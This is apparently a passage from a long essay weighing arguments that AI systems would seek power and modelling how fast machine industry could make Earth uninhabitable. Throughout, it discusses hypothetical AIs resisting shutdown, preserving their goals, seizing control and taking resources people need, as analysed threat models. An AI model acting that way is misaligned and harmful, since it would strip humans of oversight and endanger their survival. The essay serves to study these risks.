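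In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that writers on AI risk often conflate. The weakest is that certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving many different final goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would pursue those things. The strongest is that many would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

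Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The weakest claim is about single goals, but an agent usually has several and won't sacrifice all the others to one of them. The strongest claim is also about how far an agent will go. Thorstad very much hopes to receive his salary each month, and most people pursue money in that way. Few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people find the idea unappealing.

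Drawbacks can also stop an agent from pursuing something useful. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow observes that a billion dollars might help him, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he might fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence would face much smaller drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the AI's desires. An AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by stopping to gather resources. He is right about the time, but greater ability reduces the risk of failure, whatever the agent wants.

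Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that although a father needs some money and influence to look after his children, it doesn't follow that more would always be better for him. Svarc is replying to Cappelen and colleagues, who suggested that more capable agents tend to use more resources. He says that as agents become more capable, their goals often become more varied too, and might come to include deferring to people or avoiding violent conflict.

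Defenders of the strongest claim usually argue that developers will fail to give AI systems the goals they intend. Thorstad replies that such failures come in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals, but it would hardly be dangerous. A catastrophe requires an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that values something else enough to outweigh it. Russell imagines asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test its drugs. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, by then an old language model, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal makes it less likely that a capable system would misunderstand its instructions so crudely. But Soares's objection to language models' kind words applies here too, so the refusal is weak evidence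 about what a system with real power would want.

### What Turner's theorem counts

Some researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). In the paper's model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

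In a simplified version of their main example, the agent can shut down, go left into a room with one place to stay, or go right into a room with two. It can never come back, and it is so patient that only the reward where it finally settles matters. Suppose the four final places, including shutdown, have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards, and the agent always heads for the 3.

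| First move | Places where the agent can settle | Assignments in which this move is best |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 6 |
| Go left | 1 | 6 |
| Go right | 2 | 12 |

Each assignment is a permutation of the same reward function. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour going right over going left, they mean that, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour right as favour left. Whenever left is best, swapping the left-hand place's reward with that of one of the right-hand places makes right best. This pairs each permutation that favours left with its own permutation that favours right, so those favouring left can never outnumber those favouring right.

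The same reasoning works against shutting down, which leaves the agent with only one final state. If it had 999 other final states to choose from, shutting down would be best in only one permutation in a thousand. In the video game Pac-Man, the player's death leads straight to a single "game over" state, so a patient agent would avoid dying under most reward functions, including ones that don't resemble the game's actual score.

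Turner and colleagues define power as roughly the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best result an agent could get from its current state. If every place has a random reward between 0 and 1, this average is 1/2 when the agent can reach one place and 2/3 when it can reach two, because it can pick the better one. Keeping options open therefore tends to give an agent more power, and it also tends to be optimal.

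Turner and colleagues' theorem does not cover gathering resources. They only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone else. They also count every permutation of a reward function equally, although they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one.

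### Why the count is not a forecast

Thorstad argues that the theorem gives some reason to think that an AI that wanted to disempower humanity would resist shutdown, but no reason to think that an AI would want to disempower humanity. Power in Turner's sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek it to save the whales.

He then replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland offered 100 places to settle and the two rooms still offered three, Dreamland would be best in 100 permutations out of every 103. If such counts reliably predicted what agents do, designers could make most AIs harmless just by telling them about Dreamland. Thorstad is inclined to think that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike and value them similarly. If so,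 the number of states an action leads to is a poor guide to how likely the agent is to take it, including in the original shutdown example.

The permutations may also have little to do with the values an agent is likely to have. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another permutation, but he could not easily have ended up with those values. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more permutations would favour crime, yet he would be hardly any more likely to commit a crime. Training, even if imperfect, likewise makes an AI far more likely to have some values than others.

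A different criticism is that no real system is optimal. Defenders can point to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which extends the result to many other ways of making decisions. The extended result depends on whether changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the decision-maker towards different outcomes. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading, though he still thinks the results are informative about agents that choose by outcomes. The extension doesn't answer Thorstad's last objection, because it doesn't show which parameter settings people are likely to choose or which values training will produce.

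A defender could still argue that training controls an AI's values so loosely that they end up close to random. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, ask anyone who believes this to give clearer reasons. Without them, they argue, the goals future systems will actually have matter much more than what most possible goals have in common.

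### What random desires would predict

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random. He gives each way the world could turn out an independent random value, with the same average for all of them. In a one-off choice between any two actions, the AI is then equally likely to prefer either.

With three or more options, small biases appear in favour of more predictable actions. An action with only one possible result is worth as much as that result, which may be very high or very low in value. An action with many possible results is worth something close to their average, so it is less often the best. In one of Gallow's examples, the AI has about a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable of three actions, and about 33% and 29% chances of choosing the other two. If the AI also has desires about its own choices and how they play out, each option has at least a 25%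 chance of being chosen when there are three options, and at least 12.5% when there are four.

Gallow finds two more biases when the AI makes a series of choices. In many simple cases, the AI is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them, as Bostrom predicted. It is also more likely to make choices that lead to further choices, but this doesn't always mean trying to survive. Suppose the AI can end a game safely or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. Playing roulette opens up more possible plans, so an AI with random desires is more likely to play.

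One action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis has some truth but doesn't make catastrophe the default outcome. Removing humans might even leave an AI with fewer decisions to make, because other thinking agents tend to force decisions on it.

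A commenter on the draft objected that Gallow was comparing complete plans when he should have been comparing first moves. Nearly all the best plans could begin with improving technology even if either of any two plans was equally likely to be the better one. Suppose an agent has ten moves to reach a spot on a straight road, and each move covers up to 1 metre. If it spends the first move building a vehicle, the other nine can each cover up to 10 metres. If the spot is equally likely to be anywhere within 90 metres in either direction, the agent needs the vehicle about 89% of the time.

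Gallow replied that more plans may begin with such a move, but their results may also be harder to predict, and he didn't know which effect would be larger. The commenter suggested removing both effects by making every result certain and keeping the number of available actions the same. In the road example, the commenter is right if the agent cares only about where it ends up. But Gallow also lets an agent care about how it gets there. If every complete journey had its own random value and each first move led to equally many journeys, building the vehicle would bring no advantage. The goals people usually worry about an AI having, such as making paperclips, are mostly about results, so they fit the commenter's version better.

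### Agents close to absolute power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with random final goals will choose it more than half the time. If the position extends the range in every direction, an agent that prefers some outcomes to others is almost certain to choose it, and would accept at least a small risk to get there.

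This explains why survival is useful for so many goals. A living agent could usually produce the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing, and it could also do other things. More money, energy or computing power can similarly widen an agent's range in every direction, though Tarsney admits this is an idealisation.

In most real choices, each option offers some possibilities that the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. In a ten-outcome example of the kind of choice his proof uses, an agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the other nine.

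| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of making one likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An easily pleased agent wants protection against the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Predicting which option an unknown agent would probably choose requires knowing how common each type is.

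The problem largely disappears if an agent could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as good. Most such agents would be tempted by it unless they already expected to do very well without it or the downsides of seeking it were very large. The thesis would be much less predictive in a world with many rivals, where no agent could hope for that much power.

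Tarsney does not argue that real AIs will have random goals, and he allows that an AI might dislike seeking power. But he thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

### Whether an optimiser would keep its goals

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the prediction that rational agents will try to preserve their goals. An agent fails at means-ends reasoning if it doesn't take the necessary means to a goal it has. They argue that an agent that drops a goal makes no such mistake, since it no longer has the goal. The objection doesn't apply to the predictions that agents will gather resources and try to survive.

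One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper thought this was mostly a dispute about words. In the commenter's view, the agents to worry about are those that care about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, and it makes little difference whether anyone calls that a goal. Another reply was that people may well build AIs that judge the future by their present values, because humans roughly do this and current AIs seem to do something similar.

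If a dominant optimiser's goals could change, the people living under it would have reason for both hope and fear. An optimiser that was using up the planet might stop, but so might one that had protected Earth for centuries.

### After people have lost control

Much of this criticism is about whether an AI would try to take power. If people have already lost control, it no longer matters whether AIs tend to resist shutdown, and the risk of failure, which puts Gallow off trying to become a billionaire, is much smaller. If a machine took control by force, that would also be some evidence about its goals. Suppose one powerful AI in ten has an open-ended goal, and half of these would seize power if they could, compared with one in a hundred of the others. About 85% of the AIs that took over would then have open-ended goals. These numbers are invented, but they show how a goal that is rare among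 powerful AIs could be common among those that take over. If people had gradually put a machine in charge, its position would be much weaker evidence of such a goal.

Even if an AI took over by force, that would not prove its goals required unlimited resources. An AI with easily satisfied goals might seize control to prevent the few outcomes that conflicted with them, and then have little reason to expand.

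Thorstad's three claims have close counterparts for the planet. Earth's matter and energy would help with a wide range of goals, and a dominant optimiser would probably use some of them. The third claim, that it would use so much that humans could no longer live here, does not follow from the first two. Svarc's father would not need the whole planet to look after his children, and an optimiser with a modest goal might already control everything it needed.

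Tarsney's result about absolute power doesn't close this gap, because a machine that ruled Earth could have nearly absolute power over some outcomes and very little over others. Ruling Earth would give it almost everything it could use to keep a single library in perfect order, but only a small part of what it could use to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. None of the theorems show how common each kind of goal would be among the machines that people might build.

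Thorstad's bank robbery example gives no reason to think that an indifferent optimiser would leave the human habitat alone. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he cares about other people, and an indifferent optimiser by definition does not. It could leave the habitat alone only if it wanted a limited amount of resources or had some practical use for people. The example does give a reason to doubt that a powerful AI would be indifferent, so it supports the case that such an AI would care slightly about people.

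Tarsney points out that one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested, each has absolute power over the order. Land is different, as the choice between maize and solar panels showed. An optimiser with no interest in ruling people could still take the resources they need to survive.

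Other arguments that Earth would become uninhabitable, such as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and the case about competing machines, depend less on what most goals have in common.

The critics are right that nobody has shown that nearly every dominant optimiser would seek unlimited resources, so the usefulness of resources alone cannot justify near-certainty that Earth would become uninhabitable. But they haven't shown that such optimisers would be rare. Even an optimiser that sought limited resources might build far more industry than humans ever have, and the limit would protect people only if it was below what the planet's air, water and climate could bear.

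## How fast machine industry could make Earth uninhabitable

By a simple calculation, machines could use about 500 times as much energy as humanity does today before their heat alone warmed Earth's surface by 6 °C. But an industry that doubled in size every year would be 500 times larger in nine years.

### Why used energy ends as heat

Nearly all the energy machines use eventually becomes heat. A power station that burns fuel typically loses more than half of the fuel's energy as heat before any electricity leaves the site. The electricity then becomes heat too, through friction in motors, light falling on walls, and the operation of computer chips. Some energy is stored for a time, for example as chemical energy in refined metal. More efficient machines get more work out of each joule, but that energy still becomes heat.

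Earth loses heat almost entirely by radiating it into space, and a warmer surface radiates more. If industry adds heat, the surface warms until the outgoing radiation balances the total again. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write this balance as

(S/4)(1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴

S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre. The model divides it by four because Earth's surface area is four times the area of the disc of sunlight it intercepts. A is the fraction of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3, and Q is the waste heat from technology in watts per square metre of Earth's surface. On the right, T is the surface temperature in kelvins, σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, which converts temperature into radiated power, and τ is a number below 1 that accounts for the atmosphere sending some of the radiation back down.

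Let T₀ be the surface temperature without any waste heat, about 288 K or 15 °C. The rise in temperature is then

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

Balbi and Lingam estimate that Q, the world's energy use averaged over the planet's whole surface, is about 0.04 watts per square metre today. Greenhouse gases from human activity trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much.

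Three warming thresholds come from earlier research. A rapid rise of about 6 K (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius) might cause extinctions to spread from species to species until biodiversity collapsed worldwide. This threshold is the least certain of the three because it comes from simulated ecosystems. A rise of 12 K would make large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals. At 42 K, the average surface temperature would be about 57 °C, and water vapour would rise high enough for its hydrogen to escape into space. Earth would eventually lose its oceans, though this could take many millions of years and people would have died out long before.

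### The heat that AI gives off now

In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) warn that accumulating heat will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years, and they want AI's heat recognised as a separate planetary boundary. Their threshold is 1.5 °C of warming since pre-industrial times, which they put at 0.3 °C above the present. They calculate that this further warming requires 1.42 × 10²³ joules. Earth currently gains about 2.19 × 10²² joules a year more than it radiates away, so at that rate it would accumulate the required heat in about 6.5 years.

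That calculation does not include AI's heat. Earth's yearly heat gain comes mainly from greenhouse gases, as Zhu and Zhu acknowledge. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) puts all the heat that human activity gives off directly at only a thirty-sixth of that gain. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.7 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is about one part in 12,500 of the yearly gain. At that rate, the heat from every data centre in the world would bring the 6.5-year deadline forward by less than five hours.

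Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat a minor factor at present, but suggest that uncontrolled growth could cut the time left before warming reaches 1.5 °C to four or five years. Even for the five-year figure, AI would have to give off an average of about 6.5 × 10²¹ joules a year, roughly eleven times as much heat as all human activity produces now. Governments set 1.5 °C as a target, not as a limit to human survival, because the damage and the risk of irreversible changes grow with further warming.

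### How fast automated industry could grow

Industry today grows slowly partly because it cannot manufacture workers. A country that doubled its number of factories would have nobody to staff the new ones. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, asks what would happen if robots and AI could do all the work but technology otherwise stayed the same.

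Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, starts from the US government's input-output tables. These list what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as the ore, coal and electricity used to make steel. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry needs.

The method is easiest to see with a single industry that makes machines from machines. Suppose it owns 150 units of equipment and produces 100 units a year. It uses up 30 as materials and needs 10 to replace what wears out, which leaves 60 to add to the original 150. It therefore grows at a rate of 0.4 a year. If new equipment starts work immediately, the industry doubles in about 1.7 years. For many industries at once, the equation is

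x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry, and g is the growth rate they all share. For each unit of yearly output, table A gives the materials an industry uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K the equipment it must own. (This A is unrelated to the A used above for reflected sunlight.) The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest possible g and the mix of industries that achieves it. In Binder's results, machinery's share of output in that mix is about 16 times its present share, and metal production's is about 11 times.

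*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, the first technical post behind the essay, adds obstacles one at a time. These figures are for plants that run continuously except during maintenance.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Industry has to build its own robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
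| Mining and energy supply need more equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Equipment takes a month to enter use, and buildings six months | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Some of the output goes to consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

This calculation assumes that robots cost $30,000 each. If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Rougher calculations that assume free labour give doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years for 16 rich countries, including the United States, so the result doesn't depend much on American methods.

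Some people expect the supply of computer chips to hold growth back. According to one reply in the discussion under *AI Industrial Takeoff — Part 1*, a version of the same post, it wouldn't, because chips make up too little of the equipment such an economy would need, even if they were expensive. That reply applies to the long run, and chip factories could still cause delays in the first few years.

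Growth would start more slowly because the present economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* models the shift toward making machines one industry at a time, while keeping people's consumption at today's level or above. Machinery output doubles within months, but electricity takes roughly four to five years to double because power generation is a large industry and needs a lot of equipment to expand. The second doubling takes about half as long. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most.

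The argument is weaker on minerals. The first post estimates the difficulty of mining only up to an economy ten times the present size, a little over three doublings. By then each tonne of copper would take about three times as much mining equipment, and oil would have run out well before. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron is plentiful. But nine doublings would make the economy about 500 times larger, so a forecast of that much growth has to assume substitutes or better technology as well as robots.

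Better technology could also make growth much faster. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides this growth into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, perhaps raising physical output tenfold. Then robot factories build more robot factories, with an initial doubling time of around a year. Finally, very small machines assemble almost anything, and the doubling time might fall to days or weeks.

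Davidson and Hadshar base the last figure on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so things with brains and bodies can multiply that fast. That doesn't mean an industrial economy could, because it would also have to make steel and computer chips.

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* estimates the limit on industrial growth from how fast the energy supply could double. A power supply cannot double until it has produced as much energy as it takes to build a second one like it, so the post proposes solar panels that take very little energy to make. These are plastic films that weigh about 100 grams per square metre and are built to last a year instead of decades. The energy supply could double in about ten days to a month, including the effects of cables, storage, factories and delays. This is an upper limit on speed,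 because other industries might be slower and some of the components don't yet exist at scale.

### From doublings to years

Balbi and Lingam's formula gives the amount of waste heat that would eventually produce each rise in temperature. The table shows how many doublings it would take to reach that amount from today's 0.04 watts per square metre, assuming that energy use grows as fast as industry. The 35-year column is close to the historical rate, since energy use has grown by about 2% a year during the industrial era.

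| Warming | Waste heat (W/m²) | Doublings | Doubling every 1.2 years | Every 2.2 years | Every 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | 20 | 9 | 11 years | 20 years | 315 years |
| 12 K | 42 | 10 | 12 years | 22 years | 350 years |
| 42 K | 172 | 12 | 14 years | 27 years | 420 years |

If the first doubling took four years and the second took two, as Binder expects for electricity, the first column would become about 14, 16 and 18 years. The thresholds would be reached so close together in time that it hardly matters which one is right. If the estimate of how much heat people or ecosystems can stand is off by a factor of two, the date changes by only one doubling time. Halving the energy needed per unit of output changes it by the same amount.

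These dates would come sooner if growth sped up. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the doubling time starts at a year, nine doublings would take a little over five years instead of nine, and warming would rise from 6 K to 42 K in four and a half months.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) makes a similar calculation with a growth rate of 15% a year, and finds that Earth would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years. The rate comes from the recent growth of data centres, but the paper applies it to all the energy people use. Data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and starting from their energy use alone would add about 40 years.

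Balbi and Lingam's formula leaves out climate feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. It gave a rise of 0.36 K in a case where detailed simulations of industrial regions gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. The usual estimate for carbon dioxide, about 3 °C of warming for a doubling of its concentration, implies more than twice as much warming per watt as the formula does. If waste heat had the same effect, slightly less than half as much of it would be enough to reach the 6 K threshold.

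The oceans, however, would delay the warming, because they take years to heat up and the formula gives only Earth's final temperature. If waste heat doubled every 1.2 years, then using Zhu and Zhu's figure for the heat capacity of the climate system, average surface warming would pass 6 K about three years later than the table shows. Feedbacks would hardly change this timing, since most of the heat would still be going into the sea. Land warms faster than water, though, so people would feel the change sooner than the average suggests.

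To keep growing at a constant rate, industry also needs a constant supply of energy. Producing waste heat of 20 watts per square metre would take about 320,000 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). Nachtrieb and Smith list coal, oil, gas and uranium resources totalling about 640,000 exajoules, enough for two years at that rate. Machines could get more energy from the uranium by using reactors that make more of their own fuel, or they could fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater. The oceans hold enough deuterium to supply 320,000 exajoules a year for nearly 50 million years, but nobody has yet built a commercial fusion plant. Without a source like these, industry on the ground would have to run on sunlight.

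### Sunlight and land

Solar power causes less warming, because most of the sunlight that panels collect would have heated the ground anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the surface would otherwise have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, this extra heat is at most 30% of the power the panels produce. Perfectly black panels over all the world's land would warm Earth by nearly 9 K, and covering the oceans as well would raise this to 27 K. These figures are probably too high, because clouds reflect much of the light before it can reach the panels. Power beamed down from collectors in space, however, would add heat that Earth would not otherwise have received.

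Solar-powered industry would take up the land instead. Real solar farms supply about 10 watts per square metre, so covering every continent with them would yield about 70 times humanity's present energy use, or a little over six doublings. Without fossil fuels, Binder expects doubling times closer to two years than one, so this would take 12 or 13 years, plus a few more for the slow start. The thin films in the fourth post would supply about 40 watts per square metre in a sunny place, which allows two more doublings. At that post's fastest rates, they could cover the land in three to eight months.

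Machines might leave farmland until last, because deserts are sunnier and emptier. Farms and pasture take up about a third of the world's land. If machines had covered the other two-thirds and kept growing at the same rate, they would cover the farmland in little more than half a doubling time. People would starve when the panels had warmed the planet by far less than 12 K.

### Greenhouse gases

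Burning fossil fuels would ruin the climate sooner than waste heat would. Binder thinks climate damage would limit the use of at least coal and gas before scarcity did, but that limit applies only if somebody wants to avoid the damage. In the first post, before allowing for construction delays, an economy running on fossil fuels doubles in 0.9 years, compared with 1.4 for nuclear power and 1.5 for solar power with batteries. An optimiser that wanted to grow quickly and was indifferent to the damage would therefore have a reason to burn coal first.

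People now emit about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, and climate scientists expect roughly 0.45 °C of warming for every trillion tonnes. If an industry with today's mix of fuels doubled every 1.2 years, it would have emitted more than 8 trillion tonnes after seven doublings, or a little over eight years. That is enough for almost 4 °C of further warming, though the rule becomes unreliable for such large amounts. Waste heat at that point would add only about 1.5 °C by the formula, even after the oceans had finished warming in response.

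Some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat per tonne as carbon dioxide, and a few last for millennia. Machines could release them by accident or on purpose. In a 2025 study of extinction risk from AI, the research organisation RAND examined deliberate changes to the climate, among other routes. It concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but could not rule it out. RAND was considering an AI that tries to kill everyone. An industry that merely ignored the climate would not have that aim, but it could have far more factories releasing these gases.

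### Water and air

Machines could use water and air as raw materials, but Earth has so much of both that they would deplete them slowly. Each cubic metre of seawater contains only 33 grams of deuterium, so extracting all of it would leave the oceans almost full. Fresh water is much scarcer. An industry giving off 20 watts per square metre of Earth's surface would need to evaporate about 130,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year to cool itself, more than three times the flow of all the world's rivers. It could use seawater instead, but an indifferent optimiser would use river water if that were more convenient.

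Oxygen would last longer. Burning all the coal, oil and gas in Nachtrieb and Smith's table would use up about 4% of the oxygen in the air, and burning every living thing on Earth would use about 0.1%. People in the highest permanent settlements have lived with a little over half the oxygen pressure at sea level. Factories could therefore gradually exhaust the oxygen, as in Critch's story, only through some other process on a vast scale, and heat or hunger would almost certainly kill people first.

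### Blocking the Sun

An industry in space could make Earth too cold. If collectors closer to the Sun than Earth blocked 10% of the Sun's light evenly in all directions, Earth would cool by about 7.5 K according to Balbi and Lingam's formula. That is somewhat more than the temperature difference between the last ice age and today. Blocking 20% would bring Earth's average temperature below freezing. Spreading ice would reflect more sunlight and cool the planet further.

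Capturing a tenth of the Sun's output would take much more growth than ruining Earth's surface. That is nearly two trillion times humanity's present energy use, so energy use would have to double about 41 times. This would take almost half a century if each doubling took 1.2 years, or three or four years if each took a month.

Shade could also protect people. Blocking about 9% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would offset waste heat of 20 watts per square metre, although crops would get less light. Balbi and Lingam mention both shading Earth and moving energy-intensive industry off the planet. Either would slow the machines or use some of their resources, so an optimiser would need a reason to do it. It would also have to act early, because at these rates half the growth between a safe climate and a lethal one happens in the last doubling.

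## What keeping Earth habitable would cost, and whether a low price is enough

To keep Earth habitable, a dominant optimiser would have to let sunlight keep reaching the planet, leave most of Earth's rock and metal in place, and probably expand a little later than it otherwise could. All three are tiny losses compared with what a spacefaring machine could reach, but they could matter much more to an optimiser that was impatient or had rivals.

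### Sunlight

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius R of about 6,370 km. By the time sunlight has travelled the 150 million km to Earth, a distance d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth therefore intercepts a share of

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An optimiser that surrounded the Sun with collectors would give up that much by letting Earth's light through.

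The gap in the collectors would have to let through more light than Earth receives, because the Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth. A layer of collectors halfway between them would need a hole 700,000 km across for the whole Sun to shine on Earth. About 5.5 millionths of the Sun's light would pass through this hole, some 12,000 times as much as Earth receives. A second layer farther out could catch nearly all of the light not headed for Earth.

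Heat is a harder problem, because collectors absorb sunlight and give off infrared radiation. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that life on Earth could survive only if a sphere of solar panels lay beyond Earth's orbit, and that even this would warm the planet. A complete sphere there would warm it by 140 K, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. A partial one, at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, could capture 4% of the Sun's output and warm Earth by less than 3 K. If the optimiser had to stop there, it would give up 96% of the Sun's output to spare Earth. But it might be able to capture more. One reader of Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* suggested that it could direct the infrared away from Earth or put a shield above the planet, and thought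 that this would still take very little of the energy it collected.

Even the whole Sun is a small loss to an optimiser that can reach other galaxies. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) estimates that all the galaxies a civilisation starting now could affect together emit about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, or 10²⁰ times the Sun's output.

### Matter

The masses of the eight planets in NASA's *Planetary Fact Sheet* add up to about 447 Earths. Earth therefore has 0.22% of the total, almost five million times its share of sunlight. Jupiter alone makes up 318 of the 447. When the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for stars surrounded by such structures in 1960, he had Jupiter in mind as the building material. Spread around the Sun at Earth's distance, it would form a shell two to three metres thick, according to *Making Habitable Worlds* (2023).

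But Jupiter consists mostly of hydrogen and helium. Earth has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, so an optimiser that wanted silicon and iron would give up much of the most convenient supply by sparing Earth. It could still build a great deal without it. Peters's partial sphere needs 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, about 2% of Earth's mass, and Venus probably contains several times that much silicon.

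In the long run, the optimiser could use other stars to replace any resources it left on Earth. It would mainly lose time, because it would have fewer resources to build up its industry at the start.

### Time

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so light that leaves here today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord puts this limit at 16.5 billion light-years and calls everything within it the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies. If distances are measured in a way that factors out the expansion, the radius is shrinking by about one light-year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about

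3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds the loss from waiting to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies, a year. Slower spacecraft could reach fewer galaxies, but a year's delay would put almost the same proportion of them out of reach for any speed of at least 2% of the speed of light.

The last two rows of this table are Ord's, and the others scale his yearly figure.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
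|---|---|
| 2 days | About 1 in a trillion |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| 5 years | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that it would take well under a billionth of all the resources that AIs will eventually reach. On Ord's figures, a month's delay would account for only a sixtieth of that billionth.

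The length of the delay is less certain. Suppose machines that spared Earth had to start in space with a thousandth of the industry they could otherwise have had. They would need about ten doublings to catch up. If they doubled every three days, this would take a month. At 1.2 years per doubling, one of Binder's estimates for automated industry, it would take 12 years, and more than two billionths of the reachable galaxies would be lost. Christiano, replying under *But why would the AI kill us?*, says the delay would be hours or days on the views of Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, though he finds those views implausible. The people most convinced that AI would kill everyone therefore hold views that imply an especially short delay from sparing humanity.

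An optimiser might also wait to improve its chance of success. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises that chance by one part in five billion. An optimiser that spent several years testing its probes could spare Earth during that time and lose less than the loss given in the table, provided the tests didn't need Earth's resources.

These figures assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains that a limit of this kind exists only if it does. If the acceleration stopped for good, a patient optimiser would have even less reason to hurry.

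### Earth, shelters and digital copies

Greenblatt ranked preserving Earth as the option that would use the most resources, followed by shelters and then digital copies. If resources are lost mainly through delay, his limit of a billionth of all resources for preserving Earth is equivalent to waiting five years, and his limit of a trillionth for digital copies is equivalent to waiting two days.

The options rank in the same order by energy use. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Yudkowsky calculates that all living human bodies use about 800 billion watts, roughly 1/200,000 of that. Growing their food takes more energy, because a good maize crop turns only about 0.25% of the sunlight on a field into food energy. Shelters that grew maize could feed everyone with about 1/500 of the sunlight Earth receives. Stored copies would use almost no energy unless the optimiser ran them.

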